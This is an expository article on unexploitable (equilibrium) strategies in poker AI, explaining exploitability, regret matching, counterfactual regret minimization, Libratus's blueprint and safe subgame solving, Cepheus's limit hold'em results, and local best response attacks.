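# Unexploitable play in poker AI, and whether the idea applies to open-ended conflict

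## What does it mean for a strategy to be unexploitable?

In game theory, an unexploitable strategy is one that no opponent can beat on average, even one who knows the strategy in full. The idea has an exact meaning in two-player games where one side's gain is the other side's loss. Artificial intelligence researchers have pursued this idea most intensively in poker. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em by approximating such a strategy. Their later program Pluribus beat professionals at a six-player table, but Brown and Sandholm (2019) acknowledge that its methods have no comparable guarantee. Whether anything similar is possible in war, cyber conflict or bargaining depends on what conditions the exact definition requires.

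Poker was part of game theory from the start. The idea of an unexploitable strategy rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games", 1928). According to Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, both he and the French mathematician Émile Borel wanted a mathematical rationale for bluffing. A theory of chess doesn't need one because both players see the whole board, but poker players have to act without seeing each other's cards, while giving away as little as possible about their own.

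### Strategies, equilibria and the value of a game

In the technical sense, a strategy gives the probability of each action in every situation a player could face. Bowling and colleagues set this out with a game tree, in which each branch is an action or a chance event such as a deal, and each end point has a payoff for each player. Points that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards look identical to the player who must act, so the strategy must assign them the same action probabilities. Game theorists call a group of such points an information set.

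"Bluff now and then" is therefore not a strategy, though "with the lowest card, bet one time in five" could be part of one. Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards and a single round of betting, has 12 information sets, six for each player. Each offers two actions, so six probabilities make a complete strategy for one player. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game with fixed bet sizes, has about 319 trillion information sets, so a strategy for it has the same form but is much longer.

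A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero however the game ends. Poker between two people is zero-sum as long as the house takes no cut and the players care only about chips.

Every fixed strategy has a best response, the strategy that earns the most against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only their own. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, called such a set "self-countering" and proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players may randomise.

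A more cautious way to choose is to work out, for each strategy, the worst average result the other players could inflict, and then pick the strategy whose worst result is best. This is the maximin strategy, and the average result it guarantees is the player's security level.

In most games the cautious choice and the equilibrium choice have no particular reason to agree. In two-player zero-sum games they coincide, and von Neumann's minimax theorem is the reason. Rock-paper-scissors shows what he had to overcome. Score a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and suppose for a moment that nobody may randomise. A player who has to announce a throw in advance can guarantee no better than −1, because the opponent simply picks the throw that beats it. A player who hears the other's announcement first can always get 1. The order of commitment decides everything. Von Neumann proved that once players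 may randomise, this gap closes completely in every finite two-player zero-sum game:

$$\max_{x}\,\min_{y}\,u(x,y)\;=\;\min_{y}\,\max_{x}\,u(x,y)\;=\;v$$

Here *x* is the first player's strategy, *y* is the second player's, and *u*(*x*, *y*) is the first player's average payoff when *x* is played against *y*. On the left, the first player commits to a strategy, and the opponent studies it and picks the most damaging reply. In the middle, the opponent commits first. Both orders give the same number, the game value *v*, which is the average result a player can guarantee when both sides play perfectly. A player who commits to the right strategy therefore loses nothing by letting the opponent read it, so long as the individual random draws stay secret. Borel had suspected that some games might have no value even with randomising allowed, according to the survey *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*.

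In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average result is the same in every equilibrium. Nash noted that this need not hold in other games. The equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that the first player's strategy from one and the second player's strategy from another still form an equilibrium. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) describes this property. So a player can compute an equilibrium strategy alone, without knowing which equilibrium the opponent has in mind, and the guarantee still holds.

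### Measuring the distance from perfect play

Few real strategies are perfect, so researchers want a measure of how far a given one falls short. Exploitability is that measure: how much more a strategy loses on average to its worst-case opponent than a perfect strategy would. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it as the game value minus the result against a best response. In the notation above, for the first player,

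$$\text{exploitability}(x)\;=\;v-\min_{y}\,u(x,y)$$

The opponent's best response is the *y* that attains the minimum. Exploitability is never negative, because no strategy can guarantee more than the game value. A strategy is unexploitable exactly when its exploitability is zero.

A player who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 0.25 points a round to an opponent who always throws paper. Rock loses (½ × −1), paper ties (¼ × 0), and scissors wins (¼ × 1). The table shows the same calculation for each constant opponent and for two other strategies.

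| Strategy | Against constant rock | Against constant paper | Against constant scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Rock ½, paper ¼, scissors ¼ | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can find a strategy's worst expected payoff by checking only the three constant opponents. Against an opponent who mixes throws, its expected payoff is a weighted average of the three columns, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The game's value is zero because the rules treat both players alike, so exploitability here is the lowest column value with its sign reversed.

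The uniform strategy is also the only unexploitable one. If a player throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, the player's average results against constant rock, paper and scissors are *p* − *s*, *s* − *r* and *r* − *p*. These add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is negative, and an opponent can profit by repeating the corresponding throw. All three are zero only when the probabilities are equal. Exploiting an opponent is also risky, because constant paper loses a full point a round to anyone who notices and switches to scissors.

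Published exploitability figures need some care because papers use slightly different formulas. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) measures the extra payoff an opponent can collect above the equilibrium value, which in a zero-sum game equals the player's loss relative to equilibrium. Other papers score a pair of strategies, one for each player. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages what the two players could gain by deviating, while a related measure called NashConv takes the sum and so is twice as large. Scoring the pair is practical because the two game values cancel, so the result can be computed without knowing the value of the game, as Timbers and colleagues show. The hard part is finding the best responses, which cannot be computed exactly in the largest poker games.

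Exploitability also measures only how a strategy does in the worst case. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that has one losing line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, because a best response beats either of them every time, but nobody would call them equally good at chess. Low exploitability guarantees that no opponent can gain much against a strategy, while high exploitability shows that a winning reply exists but doesn't show how hard it would be to find.

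### What the guarantee does not promise

The guarantee covers average results. Luck can decide a single hand, and even a long session is weak evidence of a strategy's average result. Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb per hand), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open play. In heads-up limit hold'em, the result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 mbb. If two perfect players alternated seats for 1,000 hands, either could easily finish about 160 big blinds ahead.

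Bowling and colleagues imagined an opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or roughly 61 million hands, and always makes the most damaging reply. Against a strategy with an exploitability of 1 mbb per hand, this opponent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind. They therefore counted a game as "essentially solved" once a strategy's exploitability fell below 1 mbb per hand. Such a strategy is not perfect, but a human lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish it from one that is.

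An "unbeatable" strategy can still lose on average if the rules favour the other seat. Brown and Sandholm say that equilibrium play avoids losing on average only if neither side has a built-in advantage or the players take turns in the better position. In heads-up limit hold'em the dealer has such an advantage, which Bowling and colleagues bounded between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb per hand. A perfect player who never deals therefore loses close to 90 big blinds per 1,000 hands to a perfect dealer. That player's exploitability is still zero, because the game value from that seat is negative and no strategy could have done better. If the players alternate seats, the two values cancel over each pair of hands, as *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) points out, and the perfect player at least breaks even on average. Researchers often also replay the same cards with the seats reversed,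 which removes some of the luck.

An unexploitable strategy also need not win anything. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform player averages zero against both an expert and someone who always throws rock. A programmer who enters rock-paper-scissors tournaments reports, in a forum post titled *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, that bots built to predict their opponents won between 60 and about 80 per cent of their matches against the field. A uniform bot would have broken even on average against every opponent.

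In poker, unlike rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium strategy can profit from an opponent's mistakes. Every throw in rock-paper-scissors does equally well against the uniform strategy, but a poker player who habitually folds strong hands gives up chips even to an opponent who isn't trying to exploit the habit. Brown and Sandholm observe that if the other player chooses such inferior actions, equilibrium play wins on average without adapting to them.

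The profit can be considerable. Bowling and colleagues let visitors to a website play heads-up limit hold'em against Cepheus, their near-perfect program for that game, and sorted the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands into five tiers of skill. Cepheus won 225 mbb per hand from the weakest tier and 87 from the strongest. A professional commonly hopes to win about 50 from a weaker opponent. The visitors were self-selected and the top tier was probably well short of the best professionals, so the figures reflect ordinary players' errors more than what an expert would lose. A best response to each visitor would have won at least as much as Cepheus did, but would itself have been exploitable.

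### What the definition takes for granted

A game, in the sense of the encyclopedia entry *Game Theory*, makes explicit the rules of interaction, the strategies open to each player and their preferences over outcomes. Exploitability needs all of that, and somewhat more. Its ingredients are these:

- A fixed set of players. The formula has one *x* and one *y*, and nobody joins or leaves halfway.
- A known set of legal actions for each player. The minimum runs over every strategy the opponent could use, so the opponent's options have to be on the list before anyone can search it.
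- Known rules of information, which settle what each player has seen at the moment of acting and, with it, what counts as a strategy.
- Known payoffs at every end point. Without them *u*(*x*, *y*) has no value to compute.
- Opposed interests. The opponent who does best is then also the opponent who does the most harm, and the two sides of the minimax formula meet at a single number.
- A strategy that can be held fixed while an opponent searches for the best reply. With one side frozen, the contest turns into an ordinary optimisation problem for the other.

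## How did Libratus approximate an unexploitable strategy?

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game in which players choose their own bet sizes, satisfies all of these conditions, so an unexploitable strategy for it exists. Nobody can compute it exactly, because the game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes how Libratus approximated it. The program computed a complete strategy for a simplified game in advance, worked out a more detailed strategy for the later part of each hand during play, and filled gaps in the original strategy overnight. All of this work uses the same basic calculation, which is easiest to follow in rock-paper-scissors.

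### Regret matching

Suppose two players each bet a dollar on rock-paper-scissors, and one throws rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, one dollar better than losing, and scissors would have won, two dollars better. A player's regret for an action is the difference between what that action would have earned and what the player actually earned, with the opponent's throw unchanged.

Regret matching, a rule that the game theorists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, turns regrets into a strategy. The player adds up each action's regrets from all rounds so far and chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. After this one loss, the totals are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the next throw is paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

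Neller and Lanctot (2013) continue the example for another round in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. The player happens to throw scissors and loses to rock. Rock would have tied and paper would have won, so rock's total rises by 1 and paper's by 2. The totals for rock, paper and scissors are now 1, 3 and 2, so the player next throws rock with probability 1/6, paper with probability 1/2 and scissors with probability 1/3.

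This would be a poor way to play against a real opponent. Anyone who knows the rule can do the same arithmetic, see that paper is now the most likely throw, and choose scissors. Regret matching is useful because a program can play both sides for millions of rounds and average all the strategies it used.

### Why the average converges

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret on both sides forces the average strategies close to equilibrium. Let *û* be the first player's average payoff per round over the whole training run, and let *x̄* and *ȳ* be the two players' average strategies. Suppose that neither player could have gained more than ε per round by using a single fixed strategy throughout. Then

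$$\max_{x}\,u(x,\bar y)\;\le\;\hat u+\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{y}\,u(\bar x,y)\;\ge\;\hat u-\varepsilon$$

The first inequality restates the first player's low regret, because a fixed strategy earns the same against the opponent's average as it earned, on average, against the opponent's sequence of strategies. The second restates the opponent's low regret, since the opponent wants *u* to be as small as possible. The first player can always secure the game value *v*, so *v* is at most the left-hand side of the first inequality, and therefore at most *û* + ε. It follows that

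$$\text{exploitability}(\bar x)\;=\;v-\min_{y}\,u(\bar x,y)\;\le\;(\hat u+\varepsilon)-(\hat u-\varepsilon)\;=\;2\varepsilon$$

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues rely on this connection between regret and equilibrium in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The proof works only when one player's gain is the other's loss, because the same *û* must appear in both inequalities to cancel.

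The argument doesn't limit how bad the strategy from any single round can be, including the last. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player leans towards rock, the other shifts towards paper, which pushes the first towards scissors, and this cycle can continue indefinitely. Averaged over many rounds, the leans cancel out. In *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, Cai (2023) found in numerical tests that several widely used variants of regret matching can fail to converge even in a game with three actions per player.

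To keep the average, the program must store and update a second copy of the strategy, and researchers are still looking for ways to avoid this. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, proved that the last strategy of one newer variant converges to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game in which each side makes a single choice. Their proof does not extend to games like poker, where players act in turn over several rounds.

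### From one throw to a whole hand of poker

A poker player makes a sequence of decisions, and the number of complete plans for a hand grows much too fast to treat each plan as a single "throw" in practice. Even in Kuhn poker, each player has six two-way choices, which give 64 plans.

Zinkevich and colleagues avoided the problem with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a self-play algorithm that runs regret matching separately at every information set. For each information set *I* and action *a*, it keeps a running total:

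$$R_T(I,a)\;=\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t(I)\,\bigl[\,u_t(I,a)-u_t(I)\,\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the ordinary regret, which is the player's average payoff from *I* onwards after taking action *a*, minus the average payoff from following the current strategy. The weight *q* is the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would bring play to *I* if the player did everything possible to get there. This "counterfactual" weighting keeps the algorithm learning about situations that the player's current strategy would avoid.

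Kuhn poker illustrates the calculation. Each player puts in one chip and receives one of three cards, numbered 1 to 3, and a bet adds one more chip. Suppose both players start by choosing at random, and the second player holds the 2 and faces a bet. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips against the 1 and loses 2 against the 3, so it averages zero. Choosing between folding and calling at random averages −0.5, so the regret for calling is +0.5. The second player holds the 2 in a third of all deals and the first player bets in half of those, so the weight is 1/6 and the total regret for calling rises by 1/12. The total for folding falls by the same amount.

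On the next iteration, the second player therefore always calls with the 2. Bluffing with the 1 then loses money, so the first player's regrets shift away from bluffing, and calling becomes less profitable. In equilibrium, the second player calls with the 2 one time in three. At that rate, bluffing with the 1 loses one chip on average, the same as giving up the hand.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is no greater than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so reducing each one locally is enough. They also bounded the average regret after *T* iterations:

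$$\text{average regret}\;\le\;\frac{\Delta_u\,|\mathcal I|\,\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Here Δᵤ is the gap between the player's best and worst possible payoffs, |𝓘| is the number of that player's information sets, and |*A*| is the largest number of actions at any of them. Quadrupling the number of iterations halves the bound. Together with the argument about averages, this bound means that CFR can bring exploitability as close to zero as its users want, given enough time and enough memory to hold the game.

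### Making the game smaller

No-limit hold'em is too large to solve directly. In the version Libratus played, both players start each hand with $20,000, the big blind is $100, and players may bet any whole number of dollars from $100 up to everything they have left. The game has 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for a computer to visit even once. Researchers therefore solve an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that merges similar hands and leaves out most bet sizes.

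Leaving out a bet size does little harm if a similar one remains, such as $100 when $101 is omitted. Brown and Sandholm mostly chose simple fractions and multiples of the pot, guided by the bets that earlier leading programs had favoured. For certain bets early in the hand, they used an optimisation algorithm instead.

Merging hands also loses information. A king-high flush and a queen-high flush should usually be played the same way, but between experts the difference can decide a hand. Libratus kept every hand distinct in the first two of the four betting rounds. For the third round, Brown and Sandholm's algorithm sorted 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million groups, about 22 to a group. For the fourth, it sorted 2.4 billion into 1.25 million groups, about 1,900 to a group.

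An equilibrium of the abstraction is not an equilibrium of the real game. Zinkevich and colleagues had already computed a strategy for a simplified version of limit hold'em that, within that version, could be exploited for only 2.2 mbb per hand. They warned that an opponent who used distinctions the simplified version left out might win much more.

### The blueprint

Brown and Sandholm call the solution of the abstraction the blueprint. They computed it with a form of CFR that samples parts of the game on each iteration instead of working through all of it. In each simulated hand, the algorithm tries every action at each of one player's decisions and draws the cards and the opponent's actions at random. It then updates the first player's regrets and swaps the roles for the next hand. The algorithm also counts how often each player takes each action while in the opponent's role, and these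 counts give the average strategy.

Libratus's version of the algorithm also usually skipped actions with very negative regret, which made it about three times as fast. Computing the blueprint took roughly 3 million core hours on a supercomputer in Pittsburgh, or about 340 years on a single core.

These shortcuts weakened the guarantee that CFR would converge to an equilibrium. There is no proof that it converges with the skipping rule. The abstraction also discarded some information about earlier cards to make room for more detail about current ones, while CFR's convergence proof assumes that players forget nothing. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that the blueprint may not have converged to an equilibrium even in the simplified game.

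The blueprint was only moderately strong on its own. It lost to Baby Tartanian8, Brown and Sandholm's previous champion program, by 8 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 15. Libratus followed the blueprint closely only in the first two betting rounds, where the blueprint was most detailed. In the last two rounds, Libratus used it to estimate what each hand was worth and computed a new strategy to play.

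### Why part of a hand cannot be solved alone

Unlike a chess program, a poker program cannot ignore positions that the game can no longer reach, because what a bet reveals about the bettor's cards depends on what the bettor would have done with other cards. Brown and Sandholm (2017) demonstrate this in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* with a game they call Coin Toss.

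A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only the first player sees it. That player may sell the coin, which earns $0.50 on average if it landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. Otherwise the first player plays on, and the second player guesses how the coin landed. The first player wins $1 if the guess is wrong and loses $1 if it is right. The second player may also forfeit instead of guessing, which gives the first player $1.

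The second player's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters. The first player then earns an average of $0.50 by playing on with heads and loses an average of $0.50 by playing on with tails, the same as from selling, so the first player's overall average is zero. If the two sale prices were swapped, the best guessing probabilities would swap too, even though the rules for guessing had not changed.

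Now suppose the second player has a crude blueprint. In it, the first player plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails, and the second player guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. Once the first player has played on, the second player tries to improve on this strategy. The obvious method is to assume the first player followed the blueprint. The coin is then heads with probability 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5), or 60 per cent, and the best reply is to guess heads every time.

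Poker researchers call this unsafe subgame solving, where a subgame is the part of the game that remains. It is unsafe because the first player doesn't have to follow the blueprint. By selling whenever the coin lands heads and playing on whenever it lands tails, the first player now averages $0.75 a game.

| Second player's strategy after the first plays on | First player's result from playing on with heads | First player's result from playing on with tails | Most the first player can average over the whole game |
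|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint: heads ½, tails ¼, forfeit ¼ | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solution: always heads | −$1 | $1 | $0.75 |
| A safe solution: heads ⅝, tails ⅜ | −$0.25 | $0.25 | $0.375 |
| Optimal: heads ¼, tails ¾ | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |

The value of the game is zero, so the last column also gives the second player's exploitability. The unsafe calculation was correct for the opponent it assumed, but it left the second player worse off than the blueprint did.

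### Safe subgame solving

To fix this, the program gives the opponent a choice at the start of the subgame before solving it. With each hand, the opponent may either enter the subgame or take an alternative payoff equal to what that hand could earn against the blueprint. In Coin Toss, the alternative payoffs are $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. Always guessing heads would now fail, because the first player would take the $0 with heads and enter only with tails, earning $1. A solution must not let any hand earn more than its alternative payoff. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) calls these enlarged subgames gadget games. It calls a solution safe if its exploitability is no higher than the blueprint's.

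Strict safety can rule out the optimal strategy. In Coin Toss, that strategy allows the first player to earn $0.50 by playing on with heads, which is more than the $0 available against the blueprint. But the concession costs nothing, since the first player could have had $0.50 by selling. Brown and Sandholm therefore raise a hand's alternative payoff by the amount the opponent must have given up to reach the subgame with it. In Coin Toss this adds $0.50 for heads, which permits the optimal strategy. In poker it lets the program give less weight to hands that a sensible opponent would have folded at the start, such as a seven and a two of different suits, and defend better against hands the opponent is likely to hold.

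Libratus also replaced the strict alternative payoffs with estimates of what each hand would earn if both sides played the subgame well. With estimates, exploitability can in theory rise above the blueprint's, but Brown and Sandholm proved a limit. Let *x*\* be the least exploitable strategy that anyone could reach by changing the blueprint only inside the subgames, and let *x*′ be the strategy that the solver finds. If no estimate is wrong by more than Δ, then

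$$\text{exploitability}(x')\;\le\;\text{exploitability}(x^{*})+2\Delta$$

The proof uses the estimates twice. Even against *x*\*, some hand might earn up to Δ more than its estimate, so the solver may choose a strategy that allows the same. A hand's estimate may also be up to Δ higher than what the hand would earn against *x*\*. In the worst case, the two errors add up to 2Δ.

Estimating values is much easier than finding good strategies. In one test on a two-round poker game, Brown and Sandholm used an abstraction 0.02 per cent of the full game's size. Its strategies were poor. Against worst-case opponents, they lost 112 mbb per hand in one seat, where perfect play would have lost 37, and lost 21 in the other, where perfect play would have won 37. Yet the abstraction's estimate of the game's value was 35 mbb per hand, close to the correct 37.

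The theorem explains why the method should work, but it doesn't give a numerical bound on Libratus's exploitability, because nobody knows Δ for the full game. The proof also covers a version of the solver that maximises the smallest improvement across the opponent's hands, whereas Libratus used the way-out version, which did far better in practice. Libratus also used unsafe solving once, when a hand first reached the third betting round, because safe solving at that point would have required stored values that made the blueprint about 50 times larger.

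The main evidence comes from games small enough for exact measurement. The table gives exploitability in mbb per hand for blueprints of varying detail.

| Game | Blueprint alone | With unsafe solving | With safe solving from estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two betting rounds, 2,000 card groups | 165.2 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| Two betting rounds, 30,000 card groups | 41.4 | 396.8 | 9.8 |
| Three betting rounds, 20,000 card groups | 345.5 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

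Unsafe solving often did well, and in a version of the two-round game with fewer bets it beat safe solving by a factor of about four. But its failures were hard to predict. In the larger two-round game, it cut exploitability by three quarters when the blueprint was coarse but multiplied it by almost ten when the blueprint was finer. Safe solving improved on the blueprint in all these tests.

### Answering bets that the abstraction left out

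An opponent can make an off-tree action, a legal move that the program's abstraction left out. Earlier programs rounded such a bet to the nearest size in the abstraction. If the abstraction includes bets of $100 and $200, rounding works for $101, but a good response to $150 may differ considerably from a good response to either size, and an opponent can choose bets to exploit this.

In the later rounds, Libratus instead built a new subgame that included the actual bet and solved it during play. It set the opponent's alternative payoff for each hand to the value of the best action in the abstraction. The solution therefore aimed to ensure that the opponent gained nothing by choosing an unusual size, whatever the hand. If the opponent made another unexpected bet, the program repeated this inside the new subgame, which is why Brown and Sandholm call the method nested subgame solving. They tested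 it on a small poker game with three bet sizes, one of which they hid from the program. Exploitability was 1,465 mbb per hand with rounding and 119 with nested safe solving.

Libratus always solved through to the end of the hand. A chess program can stop after a few moves and score the position, but hidden information makes such scores unreliable. As Brown and Sandholm later explained in their paper on Pluribus, a rock-paper-scissors program that looked only at its own throw would score all three throws as zero against an opponent who played each equally often. It might then always play rock, and the opponent could switch to paper and win.

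With nested solving, Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 28. The blueprint alone had narrowly lost to the same program, so most of Libratus's strength in that contest came from calculations made during play.

### Overnight repairs

Libratus still rounded most unfamiliar bets in the first two betting rounds, because solving that early in a hand would have required another heavy abstraction. Brown and Sandholm included many bet sizes for these rounds in the blueprint to keep the rounding errors small. They also added a third component, the self-improver, to close the gaps that opponents found in the first betting round.

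The self-improver looked for gaps between neighbouring bet sizes in the blueprint where opponents had made a lot of bets. Each of those bets raised the gap's score by its distance from the nearer neighbour. If the blueprint contained bets of half the pot and the full pot, a bet of 0.8 times the pot added 0.2. Every evening the program took the two gaps with the highest scores, chose a new bet size near the middle of each, and computed a response to it overnight. These calculations also let the opponent choose a familiar bet size. Otherwise, the program would have had to assume that the opponent made the new bet with every kind of hand.

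The repairs did not depend on who had exposed the gap, so they protected Libratus against any opponent. By the end of its match against professionals, Libratus was using these strategies, which it computed overnight, in about half of all hands.

### Why Libratus did not try to exploit its opponents

The self-improver used only the sizes of the professionals' bets, even though both sides could see all the cards from the day's hands every evening. Brown and Sandholm deliberately avoided modeling the professionals' habits to take advantage of them, because this would usually have made Libratus exploitable in turn, just as a player who always plays paper is exploitable in rock-paper-scissors. Some cautious methods avoid this problem but win less. Outside small games, the available methods for modeling opponents also needed far more hands than a human expert does to identify a weakness.

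Brown and Sandholm say that Libratus avoided exploitation only "to a first approximation". Each night it also prepared an answer to the day's most common opening-round bet, without giving the opponent a familiar alternative. That answer was riskier, so the program used it only against a player who had made the same bet eight times in a row in the same situation. The professionals changed their bet sizes almost daily, and the feature hardly mattered.

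### The match

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four heads-up specialists (Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou). The players shared a $200,000 prize pool, most of it divided according to how much better each did than the worst performer among them. Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand, or about 17,600 big blinds in total, and beat each player individually.

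To limit the role of luck, the organisers arranged the professionals in two pairs, so that whatever cards one player received against Libratus, Libratus received against that player's partner. When both sides had bet everything before the last card, they split the pot according to the average over all possible remaining cards. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002 for the result. The calculation treats the hands as independent draws from a single distribution, which is only roughly true when both sides are changing their play, but luck is unlikely to explain a margin this large over so many hands.

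Many other conditions favoured the humans. They chose the schedule, took as long as they liked over each decision, and could analyse the day's hands with software and outside helpers. They also worked together to search for weaknesses, each testing different unusual bet sizes. This made the match a much harder test for Libratus than ordinary play against strangers.

The match tested Libratus against only four professionals and did not measure its exploitability. The program also changed during the match, so a weakness the professionals found one day might be gone by the next morning. An opponent with a frozen copy of the program and unlimited time to study it would have had an easier task.

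## How exploitable are the best poker programs, and how can anyone tell?

Measuring a program's exploitability means freezing the program and calculating how much a best response would win against it. Researchers can calculate this exactly in a small enough game. In larger games, they can use a weaker attacker, whose winnings give a lower bound on exploitability. Matches between programs are the easiest to run, but the exact figures from limit hold'em show how little match results reveal about exploitability.

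### Exact figures in limit hold'em

An exact best-response calculation fixes one player's strategy and works backwards from the ends of the game. At each of the responder's decisions, it weights the opponent's possible hands by how likely the fixed strategy was to play them this way, then picks the action with the highest average payoff. This normally means visiting the entire game tree, and researchers long believed heads-up limit hold'em was too big for that. In 2011 Johanson, Bowling and two colleagues found a much faster method, which Bowling and colleagues later used to measure how exploitable Cepheus is.

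The researchers computed Cepheus with CFR+, a variant of CFR that resets negative regret totals to zero, so that the program can choose a previously bad action again as soon as it does well. The calculation ran on about 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days. Following the standard theory, the researchers also kept an average of the strategies, but they discarded it because it was more exploitable than the final strategy. The final strategy loses 0.986 mbb per hand to its worst-case opponent.

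Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially weakly solved". In a classification by the computer scientist Victor Allis, a game is weakly solved once someone has a strategy that earns at least the game value from the opening position. "Essentially" refers to the test described earlier, in which a worst-case opponent plays for a whole human lifetime. The threshold for that test is

$$1.64\times\frac{5{,}000}{\sqrt{200\times 12\times 365\times 70}}\;\approx\;1.05\ \text{mbb per hand}$$

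The fraction is the standard deviation of that opponent's average result over the lifetime. An opponent whose true advantage is 1.64 times this standard deviation will still finish behind one time in 20. This threshold is a convention, and Cepheus is just under it. Its worst-case opponent could still expect to win about 60,000 big blinds over the lifetime, with a standard deviation of nearly 40,000.

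Bowling and colleagues could measure exploitability exactly and had a near-perfect opponent in Cepheus, so they could compare the exploitability of earlier University of Alberta programs with those programs' results against Cepheus. All figures are in mbb per hand.

| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 23 |
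| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008, although a worst-case opponent would have won 235 mbb per hand from it. Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than its predecessors did, yet it was the most exploitable program in the table. Its designers had solved their abstraction in separate fragments, which allowed more detail but gave no guarantee about the combined strategy. CFR-BR's designers used the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011 but searched it for the strategy that was least exploitable in the real game. This cut exploitability by almost two thirds but made no measurable difference to results against Cepheus.

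Cepheus doesn't look for an opponent's weaknesses, so the opponent loses nothing from most of them in such a match. Luck also hides small differences. Bowling and colleagues got most of these results by playing a million pairs of hands, with the two players swapping cards within each pair. An ordinary match of 100,000 hands would have had a margin of error of 31 mbb per hand, which is larger than any loss in the right-hand column.

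### How local best response attacks a program

No-limit hold'em is too large even for the faster exact method. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed a substitute that needs less computation, local best response (LBR), an attacker that looks only one action ahead. LBR requires the probability that the program takes each action with every hand it could hold. No human opponent has that information, and researchers usually need the developers' help to get it.

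At the start of a hand, LBR removes its own two cards from the deck and treats the remaining 1,225 pairs as equally likely for the opponent. Each time the opponent acts, LBR uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities. It multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the opponent's strategy would take that action with it, then rescales the results to add up to one. LBR has access to the opponent's strategy, so it doesn't have to estimate how likely each action is.

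When LBR has to act, it assumes that nobody will bet again after its next action, though the opponent may fold to it immediately. It calculates its probability *w* of winning against the opponent's possible hands by going through every way the remaining cards could fall. For each bet size, it also calculates the probability *f* that the opponent folds, and its probability *w*′ of winning against the hands that would stay in. If the pot is *P*, calling costs *c*, and LBR considers raising by a further *a*, the average payoffs are

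$$U(\text{call})=wP-(1-w)c$$

$$U(\text{raise})=fP+(1-f)\bigl[w'(P+a)-(1-w')(c+a)\bigr]$$

Folding counts as zero, and LBR takes whichever action has the highest payoff.

Suppose the pot is 8 big blinds in the last betting round and the opponent has just checked, or passed without betting. For simplicity, assume the opponent's hand is strong, medium or weak, each with probability 1/3 before the check. The opponent's strategy is to check with a quarter of its strong hands, all its medium hands and three quarters of its weak ones. After the check, the probabilities are therefore 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8.

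LBR's hand beats only the opponent's weak hands, so checking earns 3/8 of the pot on average, or 3 big blinds. If LBR bets 8 big blinds, the opponent folds every weak hand and three quarters of the medium ones. LBR then wins the 8 big blinds in the pot three quarters of the time and loses its bet of 8 the rest of the time, for an average gain of 4. LBR therefore bluffs, since this opponent folds often enough to make betting more profitable than checking.

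LBR plays legal poker, so it cannot win more on average than a best response would. Its average winnings over many hands are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability, apart from sampling error.

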